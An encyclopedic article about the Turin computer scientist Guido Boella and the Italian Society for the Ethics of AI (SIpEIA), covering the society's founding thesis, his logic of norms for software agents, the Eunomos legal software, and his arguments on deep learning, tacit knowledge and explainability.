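# Guido Boella and SIpEIA, the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

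## Guido Boella's career and the founding of SIpEIA

Guido Boella (born 1969) is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Turin who works on artificial intelligence and law. In 2020 he co-founded SIpEIA, the Società Italiana per l'Etica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale (Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence), which brings together philosophers, jurists and computer scientists. The society initially claimed that AI would force people to revise ethics itself, and that carefully applying the old values would not be enough. Boella's background was unusual for someone making that claim, because he had spent much of his career writing rules for machines in formal logic.

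Boella's first degree was in philosophy. According to the University of Turin's *Curriculum vitae di Guido Boella*, from October 2023, he joined the computer science department as a researcher in 1999, completed his doctorate there in 2000 and became a full professor in 2015. He headed the department from October 2018 to October 2021. He helped to found the field of normative multi-agent systems, the study of groups of software agents that act under explicit norms but can break them. He has also built practical tools, including Eunomos, a system for managing legal documents, and FirstLife, a map-based social network for neighbourhoods.

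For some years he was also a vice-rector, one of the deputies to the head of the university. The rector at the time, Stefano Geuna, made him responsible for relations with business in the University of Turin's *Decreto Rettorale* (2022). His role later expanded to include AI, and he signed *Prompt. Chi parla?*, a mailing-list message, as vice-rector for both. He no longer holds the post. A new rector, Cristina Prandi, chose eight vice-rectors in October 2025, and the University of Turin's *Decreto Rettorale n. 9408 del 13/10/2025* (2025) does not list Boella among them or their delegates. Marco Aldinucci took over responsibility for AI on an interim basis. Boella's biography in SIpEIA's *Book of Abstracts* (2026), the programme of the society's latest conference, also describes him as a former vice-rector. He remains a professor, and vice-president of CIM4.0, a centre that helps manufacturers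 adopt new technology.

Understanding the society's claim requires the concept of a norm, which is a rule that sets out what an agent must, may or must not do, or what counts as what within an institution. Examples are "Drivers must stop at a red light" and "A signature on this form counts as consent".

Symbolic AI is built from rules and concepts that people write down explicitly. In a 2023 issue of Consulta di Bioetica's journal *Bioetica*, Daniel Raffini and Laura Gorrieri, two SIpEIA members, give the example of a spam filter. If the sender is not in the address book, if the message mentions a prize, if many words are in capitals, then the filter marks the e-mail as spam. Somebody has to think of every case in advance, which makes such systems expensive to build.

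Deep learning does not use the hand-written rules. Engineers show a many-layered neural network a very large number of examples, and repeated small corrections adjust its numerical parameters, of which there may be billions, until its outputs are correct. In older kinds of machine learning, developers still chose the features that mattered. To predict house prices, for example, they might include floor area and location but not the seller's first name. A deep network finds its own features, and Raffini and Gorrieri point out that these often make no sense to a human being. One can ask who wrote a given rule in a symbolic system and why, but a deep network may have no such rule, and this is a large part of why an ethics society seemed worth having in 2020.

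### How the society began

Maurizio Mori, who held the chair of moral philosophy and bioethics at Turin until 2021, was SIpEIA's president until April 2024. *Curriculum vitae di Maurizio Mori* dates his election to 11 November 2020, so the society existed in some form by then. It made its public debut at an online conference on 3 December 2020. Sapienza University of Rome's *The Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is born* (2020) announced the conference the day before and listed the event's patrons as Sapienza and the universities of Turin, Bologna and Calabria. The date of the founding deed, the text of the statute, the size of the membership and the name of the current president remain unconfirmed.

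The Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, which interviewed Boella about responsibility and AI, says that SIpEIA promotes reflection on the ethics and regulation of AI and coordinates academic, scientific and cultural work on it. These are ordinary aims for a learned society. Raffini and Gorrieri quote a more ambitious one, a "moral coordination" that can guarantee equality and well-being to those involved, which is a lot to ask of such a society.

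The programme, SIpEIA's *Per una nuova etica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2020) ("For a new ethics of artificial intelligence"), lists six speakers in the opening session. Mori explained why there should be a new society. Tiziana Catarci, a computer scientist at Sapienza, spoke on fairness and prejudice, Giovanni Sartor of Bologna on law, and the philosophers Piergiorgio Donatelli and Ines Crispini on liberal humanism and trust. Boella spoke last, and his talk was titled "An ethics for a new world?" The afternoon was more applied, with talks on courts, medical imaging and comprehensible AI.

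All six also had roles at the journal *Bioetica*, which Mori founded in 1992 and edits. By 2023 the other five sat on its scientific committee. The Consulta di Bioetica, an association for secular bioethics with about 200 members, holds the journal's copyright and handles its subscriptions. Mori has been the association's president since 2006. Secular bioethicists in Italy argue about birth, death and medicine without religious premises, usually against Catholic positions. For example, in the 2023 issue that carried SIpEIA's section, Mori questioned a universal ban on surrogacy in his editorial, and the Consulta defended free contraception and supported Pride marches in its press releases.

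So SIpEIA began partly as an offshoot of an existing intellectual circle that had a settled view of how technology changes morals. In this view, medicine had already overturned traditional ethics once, and AI would do so again.

### Does AI need a new ethics?

SIpEIA's 2020 programme opened with a fair statement of a widespread view that the society wanted to dispute. On this view, AI must serve human interests, which remain the purpose of all innovation, and human beings are exceptional because only persons have ethical autonomy, the capacity to make their own moral choices. Its proponents conclude that AI changes nothing fundamental in morals, and that people should apply the values they already hold, taking extra care because more powerful tools make abuses worse.

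According to the reply, computing power and plentiful data had made deep learning practical, which sharply increased the degree of control over humanity itself. AI would therefore transform human capacities as well as enlarge them, and open the way to "unprecedented forms of humanity". The nature of privacy was already changing. In medicine, bioethics had replaced a traditional ethics "with absolutes" by one "without absolutes", and the ethics of AI would bring a comparable renewal. Extending ethics from the human to the artificial might even lead people to treat technologies as morally relevant in their own right, either as moral agents (beings that can do right or wrong) or as moral patients (beings that others can wrong).

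These claims are separable, and they are not equally good.

Privacy is the first example. Any passer-by could always see a person walking through a city, but face recognition across thousands of cameras lets someone reconstruct that person's whole week from glimpses that were each innocent. If privacy meant keeping secrets, this would not violate it, yet the person has clearly lost something. A defender of existing values can answer that privacy was always about limiting the power that knowledge gives to others, so only the value's application has changed. That seems reasonable, but the defender still concedes that somebody had to work out afresh what the value was, which is most of what the weaker form of SIpEIA's thesis requires.

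The definition of death supports the comparison with bioethics better than any example SIpEIA offered. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working, the old test for death could not settle whether the patient was dead. Doctors and legislators had to choose a new test, because applying the old one more carefully would not have helped. If AI produces cases that an existing concept cannot settle, applying that concept more carefully will not help either.

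The comparison does not support the phrase "without absolutes". An absolute is a prohibition that holds whatever the circumstances, such as the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person. Secular bioethicists think medicine showed such prohibitions to be untenable, but Catholic moralists kept them after considering the same ventilators. The technology forced a decision about the definition of death without settling whether any moral rule is exceptionless. The parallel will therefore seem natural to readers who side with Mori on bioethics, while others will see no reason to expect AI to eliminate moral absolutes.

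The most striking and least supported idea in SIpEIA's programme is that machines might count as moral agents or patients. SIpEIA said only that extending ethics "could" lead to this, and gave no argument for it.

The case for existing values is stronger than the 2020 summary suggests. People recognise a biased hiring program or an automated fraud as wrong because they already hold standards of fairness and honesty. Anyone who proposes a new ethics has to persuade others that it improves on the old one, and can do so only by appealing to something they already accept. There is also a practical worry that a company could describe its product as a moral agent and then blame it for what the company did. The legal scholar Tomasz Braun, in his abstract for the 2026 conference, compared AI systems to corporations, since many parties jointly produce their outputs with no single mind behind them.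 Even so, he concluded that accountability has to stay with humans until the law grants such systems personhood.

Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech, a keynote speaker at the same event, gave what amounts to an example of the conservative view. Das studies the use of AI to allocate scarce goods, such as housing for homeless people or organs for transplant. He proposed to draw on two kinds of theory to judge these systems: theories of local justice, which concern how particular institutions share out what they have, and theories of street-level bureaucracy, which concern the discretion of front-line officials. Both were developed for human decision-makers. If they also work for algorithms, that is evidence that a lot of AI ethics is ordinary ethics applied to a new setting.

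Valentina Cavani, a lawyer and researcher at Modena, argued the other way in SIpEIA's abstracts. In Cavani's view, transparency and accountability suit systems that classify the world but fall short once systems generate it. The test case is synthetic data, which a model invents to resemble real data. Instead of asking who is missing from the sample, as one does with ordinary data, one has to ask what sort of reality the sample is creating. The question does shift, but a sceptic could accept all the proposed remedies without adopting a new ethics. They are transparency again, pluralism, public participation and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which companies test products alongside regulators).

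This evidence supports the modest version of the founding thesis, that AI challenges some moral concepts so much that people have to rework them. The ambitious version predicted a new kind of ethics and possibly new members of the moral community, and in 2020 that prediction was based on an analogy.

One speaker at the founding event may have rejected both. Piero Poccianti, then president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), the country's scientific society for AI researchers, asked in his title whether it makes sense to speak of an ethics of AI at all. The title fits equally well with the argument that only people have ethics and the argument that the real trouble lies in economics or politics, so it doesn't show which of these Poccianti made, if either.

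### From the founding thesis to "human-centric" AI

The society edits a section on AI ethics in *Bioetica*. It held an online meeting on AI and education in June 2021, appeared at a metaverse festival in Turin in October 2022, and signed an open letter on the European Union's AI Act in November 2023.

Boella's own outreach has been much busier than SIpEIA's. His University of Turin staff record, *BOELLA Guido*, lists 387 public-engagement activities and 305 publications. One of the activities is AI Aware, a university project that began in January 2022 to make people aware of what AI can do and where it can go wrong. It held sessions at the Turin book fair, including one on deceptive machines in May 2023. Another is MagIA (Magazine Intelligenza Artificiale), an online magazine that Boella co-coordinates and launched in Turin in May 2024, with a column by the writer Stefano Bartezzaghi. The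 staff record places AI Aware at the university, so its achievements are not evidence of SIpEIA's. From the outside the initiatives look like one enterprise, and Boella's e-mail signature linked to SIpEIA, AI Aware and MagIA side by side as "our initiatives".

The society's largest recent event for which there is a full programme was its conference at Sapienza on 2 and 3 February 2026. Boella (2025), in *Convegno SIpEIA 2026*, invited colleagues to send abstracts under the title "Ethics for AI: Challenges, Opportunities and Human-Centred Perspectives". The organisers sorted the contributions into six themes:

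- epistemology and trustworthiness
- creativity and imaginary
- education and sustainability
- law and governance
- accountability and care
- society and democracy

The first theme drew 23 entries, including Boella's paper on deep learning and tacit knowledge. Das was one of five keynote speakers. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, spoke about the return on investing in ethics. Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford spoke about defence, and the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity spoke about keeping people involved throughout the life of an AI system. The fifth speaker was Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia.

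Paglia is the surprising name because he is president emeritus of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, and so comes from the other side of the argument that formed Mori's circle. In February 2020, nine months before SIpEIA's debut, the academy launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles with IBM and Microsoft as its first signatories, as Quotidiano di Ragusa reported. In Rome six years later, Paglia said that AI "is not a moral subject" and has no conscience, experience, freedom or responsibility. He agreed with the founders about the scale of the change, calling AI a paradigm shift that affects even our understanding of the person. In response, he proposed a new humanism built on human dignity, which is close to a view that SIpEIA disputed at the start of its first programme.

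Paglia's keynote is weak evidence that the society changed its mind, since associations invite people they disagree with. It does not show a wider membership either. The call, which the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics and Technology reposted as *Ethics for AI*, required anyone whose proposal the society accepted to be a member for 2026, but that rule did not cover invited speakers. Paglia was also not yet on the list of confirmed speakers in October 2025, when the title was already fixed.

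The title and the call are harder to dismiss because they are the society's own words. In 2020 SIpEIA treated the idea that human interests stay at the heart of technology as a common opinion in need of correction. In the later call, the society promises to support technology "within a human-centered vision" and says that this matches its mission. The wording may have an innocent explanation. "Human-centric" is a stock term in European AI policy (the AI Act uses it in its first article), and the organisers may have used it without much thought. Cavani wants a new ethics and also calls the result human-centred, so the phrase clearly covers more than one position. The Italian title also uses the plural *etiche* ("ethics"), where the 2020 title had a single new *etica*, which might mean that the society now prefers to host several positions without promoting any of them.

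Still, the emphasis has shifted. The 2026 call mentions neither machines as moral patients nor an ethics without absolutes. The shift may be connected to the end of Mori's presidency in April 2024, since the 2020 text reads much like a chapter of secular bioethics, but this is a guess. The society has not publicly withdrawn the original thesis.

In December 2025, two months before SIpEIA's conference, another group, the Society for the Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence (SEPAI), held its inaugural meeting in the same city, at Roma Tre University. Blitz Quotidiano's *Intelligenza artificiale ed etica* reported more than 100 speakers in 26 round tables, including Luciano Floridi, Ned Block and Shannon Vallor. Mario De Caro and Andrea Lavazza coordinated the meeting, the energy company Enel was the main sponsor, and a Wiley journal became the official publication. SEPAI's promoters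 say that the real question about AI is whether it is just, and that without a shared ethical framework it could speed up inequality. They call for agreement on ethics and influence on policy. Their announcement does not suggest, as SIpEIA's founders did, that ethics itself will have to change.

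## Boella's research on written norms for artificial agents and on legal software

Well before SIpEIA existed, Boella worked on the narrower problem of how to give rules to software agents. A designer can build a rule into the machine so that the agent cannot break it, as a speed limiter stops a lorry from going above 90 km/h. Boella's research is about a second approach, in which the designer writes the rule down, tells the agent about it and attaches a penalty, as with a road sign and a speeding fine. The agent can then break the rule, but it incurs the penalty.

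Boella did most of the theoretical work with Leendert van der Torre, a computer scientist at the University of Luxembourg. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) argues that norms are a key element of human social intelligence, so artificial agents that collaborate with people may need them too.

The case for a speed limiter is strongest where a single violation would be disastrous. It works whatever the agent wants and however well it reasons, and nobody has to catch offenders or set fines. But a hard-wired constraint requires the designer to control the agent's internal design and foresee every situation. In an online market, the agents belong to different companies, and no single designer controls them all. Boella and van der Torre, in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, describe norms as incentives that let an organisation pursue its objectives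 without dictating each agent's internal design. An explicit norm can also allow exceptions, for example for ambulance drivers, whom a limiter would slow down too. The people in charge can amend the norm without rebuilding the agents.

A designer can use both. For example, a bank can make it technically impossible to open an account without a password and also have written rules about who deserves a loan.

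### The normative system as an agent

Agents that can break norms need a way to predict what will happen when they do. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre treat the whole system of norms, including enforcement, as if it were another agent with beliefs, desires and goals. They make clear that this is a metaphor. The "normative agent" exists only because the real agents collectively accept it, and its goals are public goals that some or all of them have delegated to it, such as avoiding accidents. The slogan for the approach is "your wish is my command", meaning that an obligation on an ordinary agent is a goal of the normative system.

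Their running example is a fenced field and an agent who would like to walk across it. In the model, the agent has an obligation not to trespass, with a fine as the sanction, when all of the following hold:

1. If the field has a fence, the system desires and has the goal that the agent stays out, and it has assigned this goal to the agent.
2. If the field has a fence and the agent enters anyway, the system desires and has the goal to recognise the entry as a violation.
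3. The system desires that there be no violations.
4. If the field has a fence and the system has recognised a violation, it desires and has the goal to fine the agent.
5. If the field has a fence, the system desires not to fine the agent, so that it does so only in response to a violation.
6. The agent desires not to pay the fine.

Walking across the field therefore becomes a violation only when the system decides to treat it as one, and imposing a sanction is a further decision. The definition gives the system a motive to make both decisions but doesn't guarantee either, much as the police may miss an offence or let it go. The agent can try to predict what the system will do, as a player predicts an opponent's move. The model can therefore represent agents who break a norm because they believe they will escape punishment, a point Boella and van der Torre stress in *Normative Multiagent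 Systems and Trust Dynamics* (2005).

Suppose the agent gains 10 by crossing the field and the fine is 30. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected fine is 6, so the agent gains 4 on average and breaks the rule. At 0.5, the expected fine is 15 and the agent complies. The gain equals the expected fine at a probability of one in three. These numbers are only an illustration. Boella and van der Torre's own formalism ranks an agent's motives by priority instead of giving them numerical values. In their version, the agent wants to trespass but wants more strongly to avoid the sanction.

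Using road signs instead of speed limiters means that a badly enforced norm offers no protection against an agent that calculates this way.

Because the definition requires the agent to dislike the sanction, it implies that a millionaire who doesn't mind paying the fine has no obligation to stay out of the field. Most people would say that the millionaire has the same obligation as everyone else and is ignoring it. The definition also leaves out duties that nobody intends to punish, which exist in law and are very common in morality. It describes how a self-interested agent responds to enforcement better than it describes what an obligation is. That narrower account may be enough for designing a marketplace of software agents.

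### Constitutive norms

A lot of law defines things, such as money, marriage, property and contracts, rather than telling anyone what to do. The philosopher John Searle called these definitions constitutive rules and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as a five-euro note. Boella and van der Torre fit them into the same metaphor, in which obligations are the normative system's goals and constitutive norms are its beliefs. For example, a fence around a field is a physical fact. Somebody's ownership of the field is an institutional fact, which is true only because the system "believes" that a fenced field counts as property.

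Constitutive norms are not strictly necessary, but they can make law easier to maintain. A legislator could forbid people to enter fenced fields, which would produce exactly the same violations as two norms saying that fenced fields count as property and that nobody may trespass on property. Boella and van der Torre sketch a proof of this equivalence for their example. With the two norms, if the legislator later decides that an inherited field is also property, one new constitutive norm extends every rule about property to inherited fields. Boella and van der Torre compare this to data abstraction in programming, where a programmer can change how a data type works internally without changing the programs that use it. Constitutive norms add extra rules, so they are worth having when many obligations share the same conditions or when the law changes often.

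The choice can also affect what the law means. Suppose a legislator wants people to be free to walk through fenced fields beside a river. The legislator can permit them to enter, so that the field remains property that others may cross, or declare that a fenced field beside a river is not property. People may walk through in both cases, but if other laws also refer to property, the owner loses more than the right to keep walkers out under the second option.

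In the model, constitutive norms can also specify who may change the norms, by what procedures, and within what limits. Under the Italian Civil Code, a contract has the force of law between its parties, so two agents who sign one create obligations that the wider system enforces as its own. The contract can also specify how further duties arise, for example that a party who misses a payment deadline owes double the fee. Boella and van der Torre call an agent who creates obligations this way a "private legislator", a phrase from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

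### Input/output logic

One needs a logic to calculate what follows from a set of norms. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, traditionally adds an operator meaning "it is obligatory that" to ordinary logic. Boella and van der Torre mostly used input/output logic instead, which van der Torre had developed with the logician David Makinson. It represents a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what the norm requires under that condition. The input describes the situation, and the output lists what ought to be the case.

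For example, the input a could be "a guest stays overnight". The norm (a, x) would then require the hotel to register a guest who stays overnight (x), and the norm (x, y) would require a hotel that registers a guest to keep the form for a year (y).

The most basic operation, simple-minded output, is

Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where A is the input, G is the set of norms, and Cn means "everything that follows logically from". The formula works from the inside out. Cn(A) contains a and its logical consequences, but not x, because nothing in logic says that hotels register their guests. G then collects what the norms require under conditions found in that set. Only (a, x) applies, so the result is x. The outer Cn adds whatever follows logically from x, which does not include y. The hotel must register the guest, and so far that is all.

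Reusable output feeds the results back in as inputs. Now x triggers (x, y), and the output contains both x and y.

The right operation depends on the purpose. A hotel that has not registered its guest has no form to keep, which favours simple-minded output for stating its current duties. Someone planning the hotel's paperwork will want to see both the duty to register the guest and the duty to keep the form, which favours reuse. Reuse also suits constitutive norms, because they come in chains. For example, a signature counts as consent, and consent counts as a legal basis for something else.

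Neither operation automatically includes the input in the output. If the input is a burglary, it should not follow that there ought to be one. Boella and van der Torre needed the same property for constitutive norms. Their earlier version implied that every fact counts as itself, so a fence would have been a legal category as well as a physical object. They moved to input/output logic to remove that implication.

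### Changing the rules

A theory of explicit norms should be able to describe what happens when legislators repeal or amend them. The standard theory of how a rational person changes beliefs is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson. It describes contraction, giving up a belief together with enough others that it no longer follows, and revision, accepting a new belief while staying consistent. In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016) replaced beliefs with rules and ordinary logical consequence with input/output logic, to see how much of the theory still holds.

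The answer depends on whether the rules are treated as a rule base or as a theory. A rule base is the list of rules as written, like a statute book, while a theory also includes every rule that the listed ones imply. Contraction worked well for rule bases, and two of the central theorems that Sven Ove Hansson had proved for belief bases still held. It was much more troublesome for theories, because the six basic AGM postulates for contraction are jointly consistent for some input/output logics but not for others.

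The problem was the recovery postulate, which requires that removing something and then putting it back restores everything one started with. Suppose a park by-law says that dogs must always be on a lead, and the council removes the duty for daytime. At most, the duty survives at night. The council then restores the daytime duty. This brings back the original rule if the logic can reason by cases: it is either day or night, and the dog must be on a lead in both, so it must always be on a lead. Basic output, a slightly stronger operation than simple-minded output, can do this. Simple-minded output yields the duty when the input includes the fact that it is day or the fact that it is night, but not when the input leaves the time open, so the original rule is not restored. Boella and colleagues showed that, in general, basic output can satisfy recovery but simple-minded output cannot.

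They also showed how to use the Levi identity to define revision in terms of contraction, so that accepting a new rule means first removing whatever contradicts it and then adding it.

Recovery already had a bad reputation among logicians, so losing it may not matter much. The more useful result for Boella's position is that the formal tools handle edits to a list of rules well, but are less good at handling changes to a theory, meaning everything the list implies. Arguments about a repeal are usually about those implications. In a later study, *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini, van der Torre, Pigozzi and colleagues point out that changing a legal rule also raises problems of interpretation, and that different formal models seem to suit different aspects of legal change.

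### Eunomos

Meanwhile Boella was building Eunomos, software for people who had to work with real statutes. It grew out of ICT4Law, a project he ran from 2009 to 2012 with about 5 million euros from the Piedmont region, according to his curriculum vitae. In *Eunomos, a legal document and knowledge management system for the Web*, Boella, Di Caro, Humphreys and colleagues (2016) report that Italy produces thousands of laws a year and that an Italian bank expects each employee to know 6,000 pages of internal regulations. They add that a new Italian law can repeal an old one without mentioning it, because the later norm prevails when both cover the same subject.

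Eunomos collects new legislation every day from official websites, including the national portal Normattiva. By 2016 its database held about 70,000 national laws. It converts each text into a structured format in which every article has its own identifier, then links the text's references to other laws. It also uses hand-written patterns to try to determine whether the text merely mentions another law or changes it. The Italian verb *sopprimere* ("to suppress") normally means a repeal, but "suppressed *by* article Y" means that article Y replaces the old text, so a more specific pattern overrides the default.

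The developers tested these patterns on 2,306 amendments that legal experts at the University of Bologna had labelled by hand. When the program reported an amendment, it was right 98.56% of the time, and it found 86.60% of the amendments in the collection. An earlier system had scored 83.0% and 71.7% on the same collection. The new program still missed about 300 amendments, and for a lawyer, missing a repeal is probably worse than a false alarm.

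A statistical classifier assigns texts to legal domains so that users see only the parts of a law that concern them. Its best accuracy, 92.72%, is less impressive than it sounds because the developers reached it only after cutting the categories from 15 to five, mostly by dropping those with few examples. This left 110 of the 156 labelled texts. Accuracy was lower on the fuller sets.

Eunomos also links legal terms to an ontology, a structured description of concepts and how they relate. It separates words from concepts because the same word can have different meanings. For example, "contract" means a bargain in common law and an agreement in civil law. When a new law redefines a concept, the ontology records the replacement and its date, so users can look up what the term meant in an earlier year.

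The specialists who maintain the database, whom the developers call knowledge engineers, still do a lot of the work by hand. They insert missing laws, correct conversion errors, confirm or change the suggested links and domains, and look for repeals that no text mentions. They also write the plain-language explanations and add relevant court decisions and scholarly interpretations.

Eunomos became the basis of Menslegis, a commercial compliance service. Nomotika, which Boella created as a spin-off of the university, distributes it. Four of the paper's authors were partners in Nomotika, so the test figures come from people with a commercial interest in the product, though they report the weaker results as well as the good ones.

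### Who translates the law?

The main objection to all of this research is that a logic of norms can be applied only after somebody has turned the law into formulas, and because the law is often ambiguous, that person must first choose a reading. The Eunomos paper gives examples. American health-privacy rules require "reasonable" efforts to notify people of certain requests for their data, and the drafters deliberately left the word vague so that it could cover letters, e-mail or later means of communication. The US Supreme Court has advised that a court may read "and" as "or" where a strict reading would defeat the legislature's evident intent.

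Eunomos does not represent legal rules in logic, although its developers had spent years working on the logic of norms. They judged rules too complicated for the knowledge engineers they had available. An extended version for banks partly structures the rules, with separate fields for who has a duty, towards whom, and what the sanction is. In 2016 the developers planned to add logic later, with software that would produce the formulas automatically from the legal text.

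Five years later, researchers in the same circle were still writing the formulas by hand. For *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021), Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues, including Boella, worked with the main hospital in Turin, which has treated some acutely ill patients at home for more than 30 years. They drew a flow chart of how the hospital admits a patient to this service and checked it against the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

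As an example, they encoded the rule on consent in defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. By default, the hospital must not process personal data. If the patient has consented, a permission to process the data overrides that default, and the hospital must remain able to prove the consent. A program called Regorous checks every path through the flow chart. It shows green if all of them comply, red if something mandatory is missing, and orange if, for example, the right steps are present but may be in the wrong order. When the result is red, it also names what is missing. The check succeeds if a user marks the admission form as involving both consent and data processing, but fails if the user marks only processing.

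Because the norms are explicit, the hospital's lawyers can maintain the file of rules while another department maintains the flow charts. When the law changes, the program can identify which procedures no longer comply.

The difficulty lies in consent, which the GDPR requires to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In the rule file, those words appear only in a description for human readers, and the logic uses a single item, "GiveConsent", which is either true or false. Before the formula can be applied, someone at the bedside has to decide whether a frail patient, perhaps with an anxious relative answering for them, has agreed freely.

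Even the part that does fit into rules can be encoded wrongly. Amantea and colleagues write that if a patient revokes consent, it is as if the hospital had never obtained it. A hospital that encoded this sentence literally would get the law wrong, because under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The wording may just be loose, since their concern was with activities still running in parallel, such as at a laboratory that has not heard about the withdrawal.

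A defender of explicit norms can reasonably reply that somebody has to interpret the law in any case, and that others can inspect an interpretation written in a rule file. A lawyer who knows Article 7 can find the faulty line and correct it, which is much harder if the misreading exists only in the habits of the admissions office.

The reply does not make the translation any easier, and the researchers don't claim it does. They call encoding the law the most critical step for companies and the most complex to automate, because it requires interpretation. Language models can now draft such rules, but someone still has to choose which interpretation to encode. The researchers also insist that the software should assist and monitor people without taking decisions for them. A person therefore still makes the bedside judgement about consent, and Boella later came to doubt that explicit rules could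 ever replace judgement of that kind.

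## Boella's later case for learned judgement over explicit rules

Boella explained these doubts in "Prevedibilità senza spiegabilità" ("Predictability without explainability"), his chapter in Marinucci's *Spiegabilità e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), a volume on explainable AI from Italy's National Research Council (CNR). He argues that the weather, living things and human language are too complex for models written by hand. Deep learning predicts them better, but people have to give up understanding how it arrives at its predictions. In 2026 he extended the argument to ethics and law.

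### Prediction without explanation

Boella starts with Newton, whose law of gravitation explains both a falling apple and the orbit of a planet. The law fits on one line, yet when three bodies attract each other, their paths soon become practically impossible to predict. Such a system is chaotic, meaning a tiny difference at the start grows until the outcomes are completely different. The weather is chaotic too, which is why forecasts are reliable for only a few days.

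His main example is GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2023. It learned from several decades of weather records, and nobody programmed the laws of meteorology into it. It could forecast hundreds of variables across the globe for the next ten days in under a minute on a single specialised chip. Boella reports that it clearly beat the most accurate conventional systems on 90% of 1,380 test targets. Those systems run a mathematical model of the Earth, written by physicists, for hours on a supercomputer. He also cites AlphaFold 3, from 2024, which predicts how proteins, DNA and RNA interact. He describes it as 50% more accurate than earlier systems.

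AI forecasting has since moved from research into daily use. GraphCast had beaten the physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and in February 2025 the centre began issuing operational forecasts from its own AI model while keeping the physics-based one running.

Boella is a computational linguist, and for decades he and his colleagues wrote grammars with local rules, such as that an article, some optional adjectives and a noun make a noun phrase. To capture meaning, they built ontologies that gave concepts sharp boundaries, although cognitive scientists such as Eleanor Rosch had been saying since the 1970s that human concepts have blurred ones. Later they counted which words tend to follow each other ("I see" is common, "I house" is not). None of these methods worked far beyond a single sentence, and in Boella's view the practical result was that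 Alexa and Siri were frustrating to talk to.

Large language models learn by repeatedly guessing the next word in an enormous amount of text. Boella suggests that this works so well because language is fractal, meaning that sentences, paragraphs and whole documents have a similar structure. Words also depend on other words many pages away. If paragraphs resemble documents in structure, what a model learns from guessing one word will also help it follow a long argument.

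Of his evidence for this, the correlations between distant parts of a text are more persuasive than Zipf's law. Under that law, the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. He says that text from the older statistical methods shows no trace of it. But a program that draws each word independently, at its real frequency, produces gibberish that follows Zipf's law and lacks the correlations.

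The chapter ends with tacit knowledge, Michael Polanyi's term for know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. People ride bicycles without knowing the physics, and children learn to talk before anyone teaches them grammar. Héder notes in *Knowing your robot* that Polanyi influenced engineers, designers and managers, mostly indirectly. In his course on cognitive systems at Turin, Boella explained how to process language with grammars and logic, and also told students that their own ability to speak was tacit. He now thinks computational linguists should criticise themselves for ignoring the second point, although he adds that for decades they had no alternative.

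Language models may have acquired something like tacit knowledge, but Boella gives two reasons to doubt that it can be extracted by looking inside them. A model may only be simulating what people do, by quite different means. Even if it works as people do, he thinks the network is as complex as the language it reproduces, so looking inside it for a set of grammar rules and logical formulas is a mistake in principle, which better computers would not fix.

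### Does complexity rule out explanation?

Boella lists three conditions for a chaotic system: several agents or factors interact, the agents adapt to their surroundings, and each acts only on local information. This is a fair description of traffic or a stock market, but it does not fit the three-body problem, because stars do not adapt and each is pulled by both of the others. Air does not adapt either. These systems are chaotic because of their sensitivity to the starting state, a property Boella himself calls the main characteristic.

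The slip matters because it merges two different difficulties. Nobody has a law for predicting what traders will do next, whereas physicists have had the law governing the motion of three stars since 1687 but still can't make long-range predictions with it. The three-star case is therefore explainable but not predictable, the reverse of the chapter's title.

Deep learning does not remove this limit. Boella concedes early on that GraphCast cannot yet account for the wingbeats of butterflies, but near the end he writes that nobody can explain why deep networks capture them. A better ten-day forecast does not show that the networks do capture them. Both of his examples from physics depended on hand-built models. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre had made by combining observations with its physics-based model. The network that Boella credits with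 solving the three-body problem, by Philip Breen and colleagues, makes predictions without using Newton's laws, but it learned from paths that a conventional program had calculated from those laws.

Boella cites Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) for the claim that networks themselves are fractal. Before training a network, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. Some settings let the training settle down, while others make the errors explode. Sohl-Dickstein mapped the border between the two kinds of settings and found that it stayed intricate as he zoomed in by a factor of more than ten billion. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on the type of network behind chatbots, Sohl-Dickstein's networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the border's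 fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 (a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2).

This finding concerns the training settings and implies very little about the trained network. One of the networks Sohl-Dickstein tested was a deep linear network, which has several layers but can only compute a linear function. Once trained, it reduces to a single table of numbers that multiplies the input. The border was fractal even for this simple network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) provides similar evidence, showing that adding a cosine ripple to a simple error function can be enough to produce a fractal border.

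A fractal is a poor example of something that no explicit rule can capture. The Mandelbrot set has endless detail, but it comes from repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant.

None of this proves that large language models have a simple description, and Boella is right that they might not, but researchers have made some progress in understanding them. He mentions Anthropic's 2024 work, which linked patterns of activity in its model Claude to particular concepts and changed the model's answers by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps between question and answer. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered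 "Sacramento". By their own account, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

So it is sometimes possible to find out why a model gave a particular answer. This is much less than extracting a grammar of English from a neural network, which Boella says nobody should expect, but it may be enough for many of the purposes for which people want explanations.

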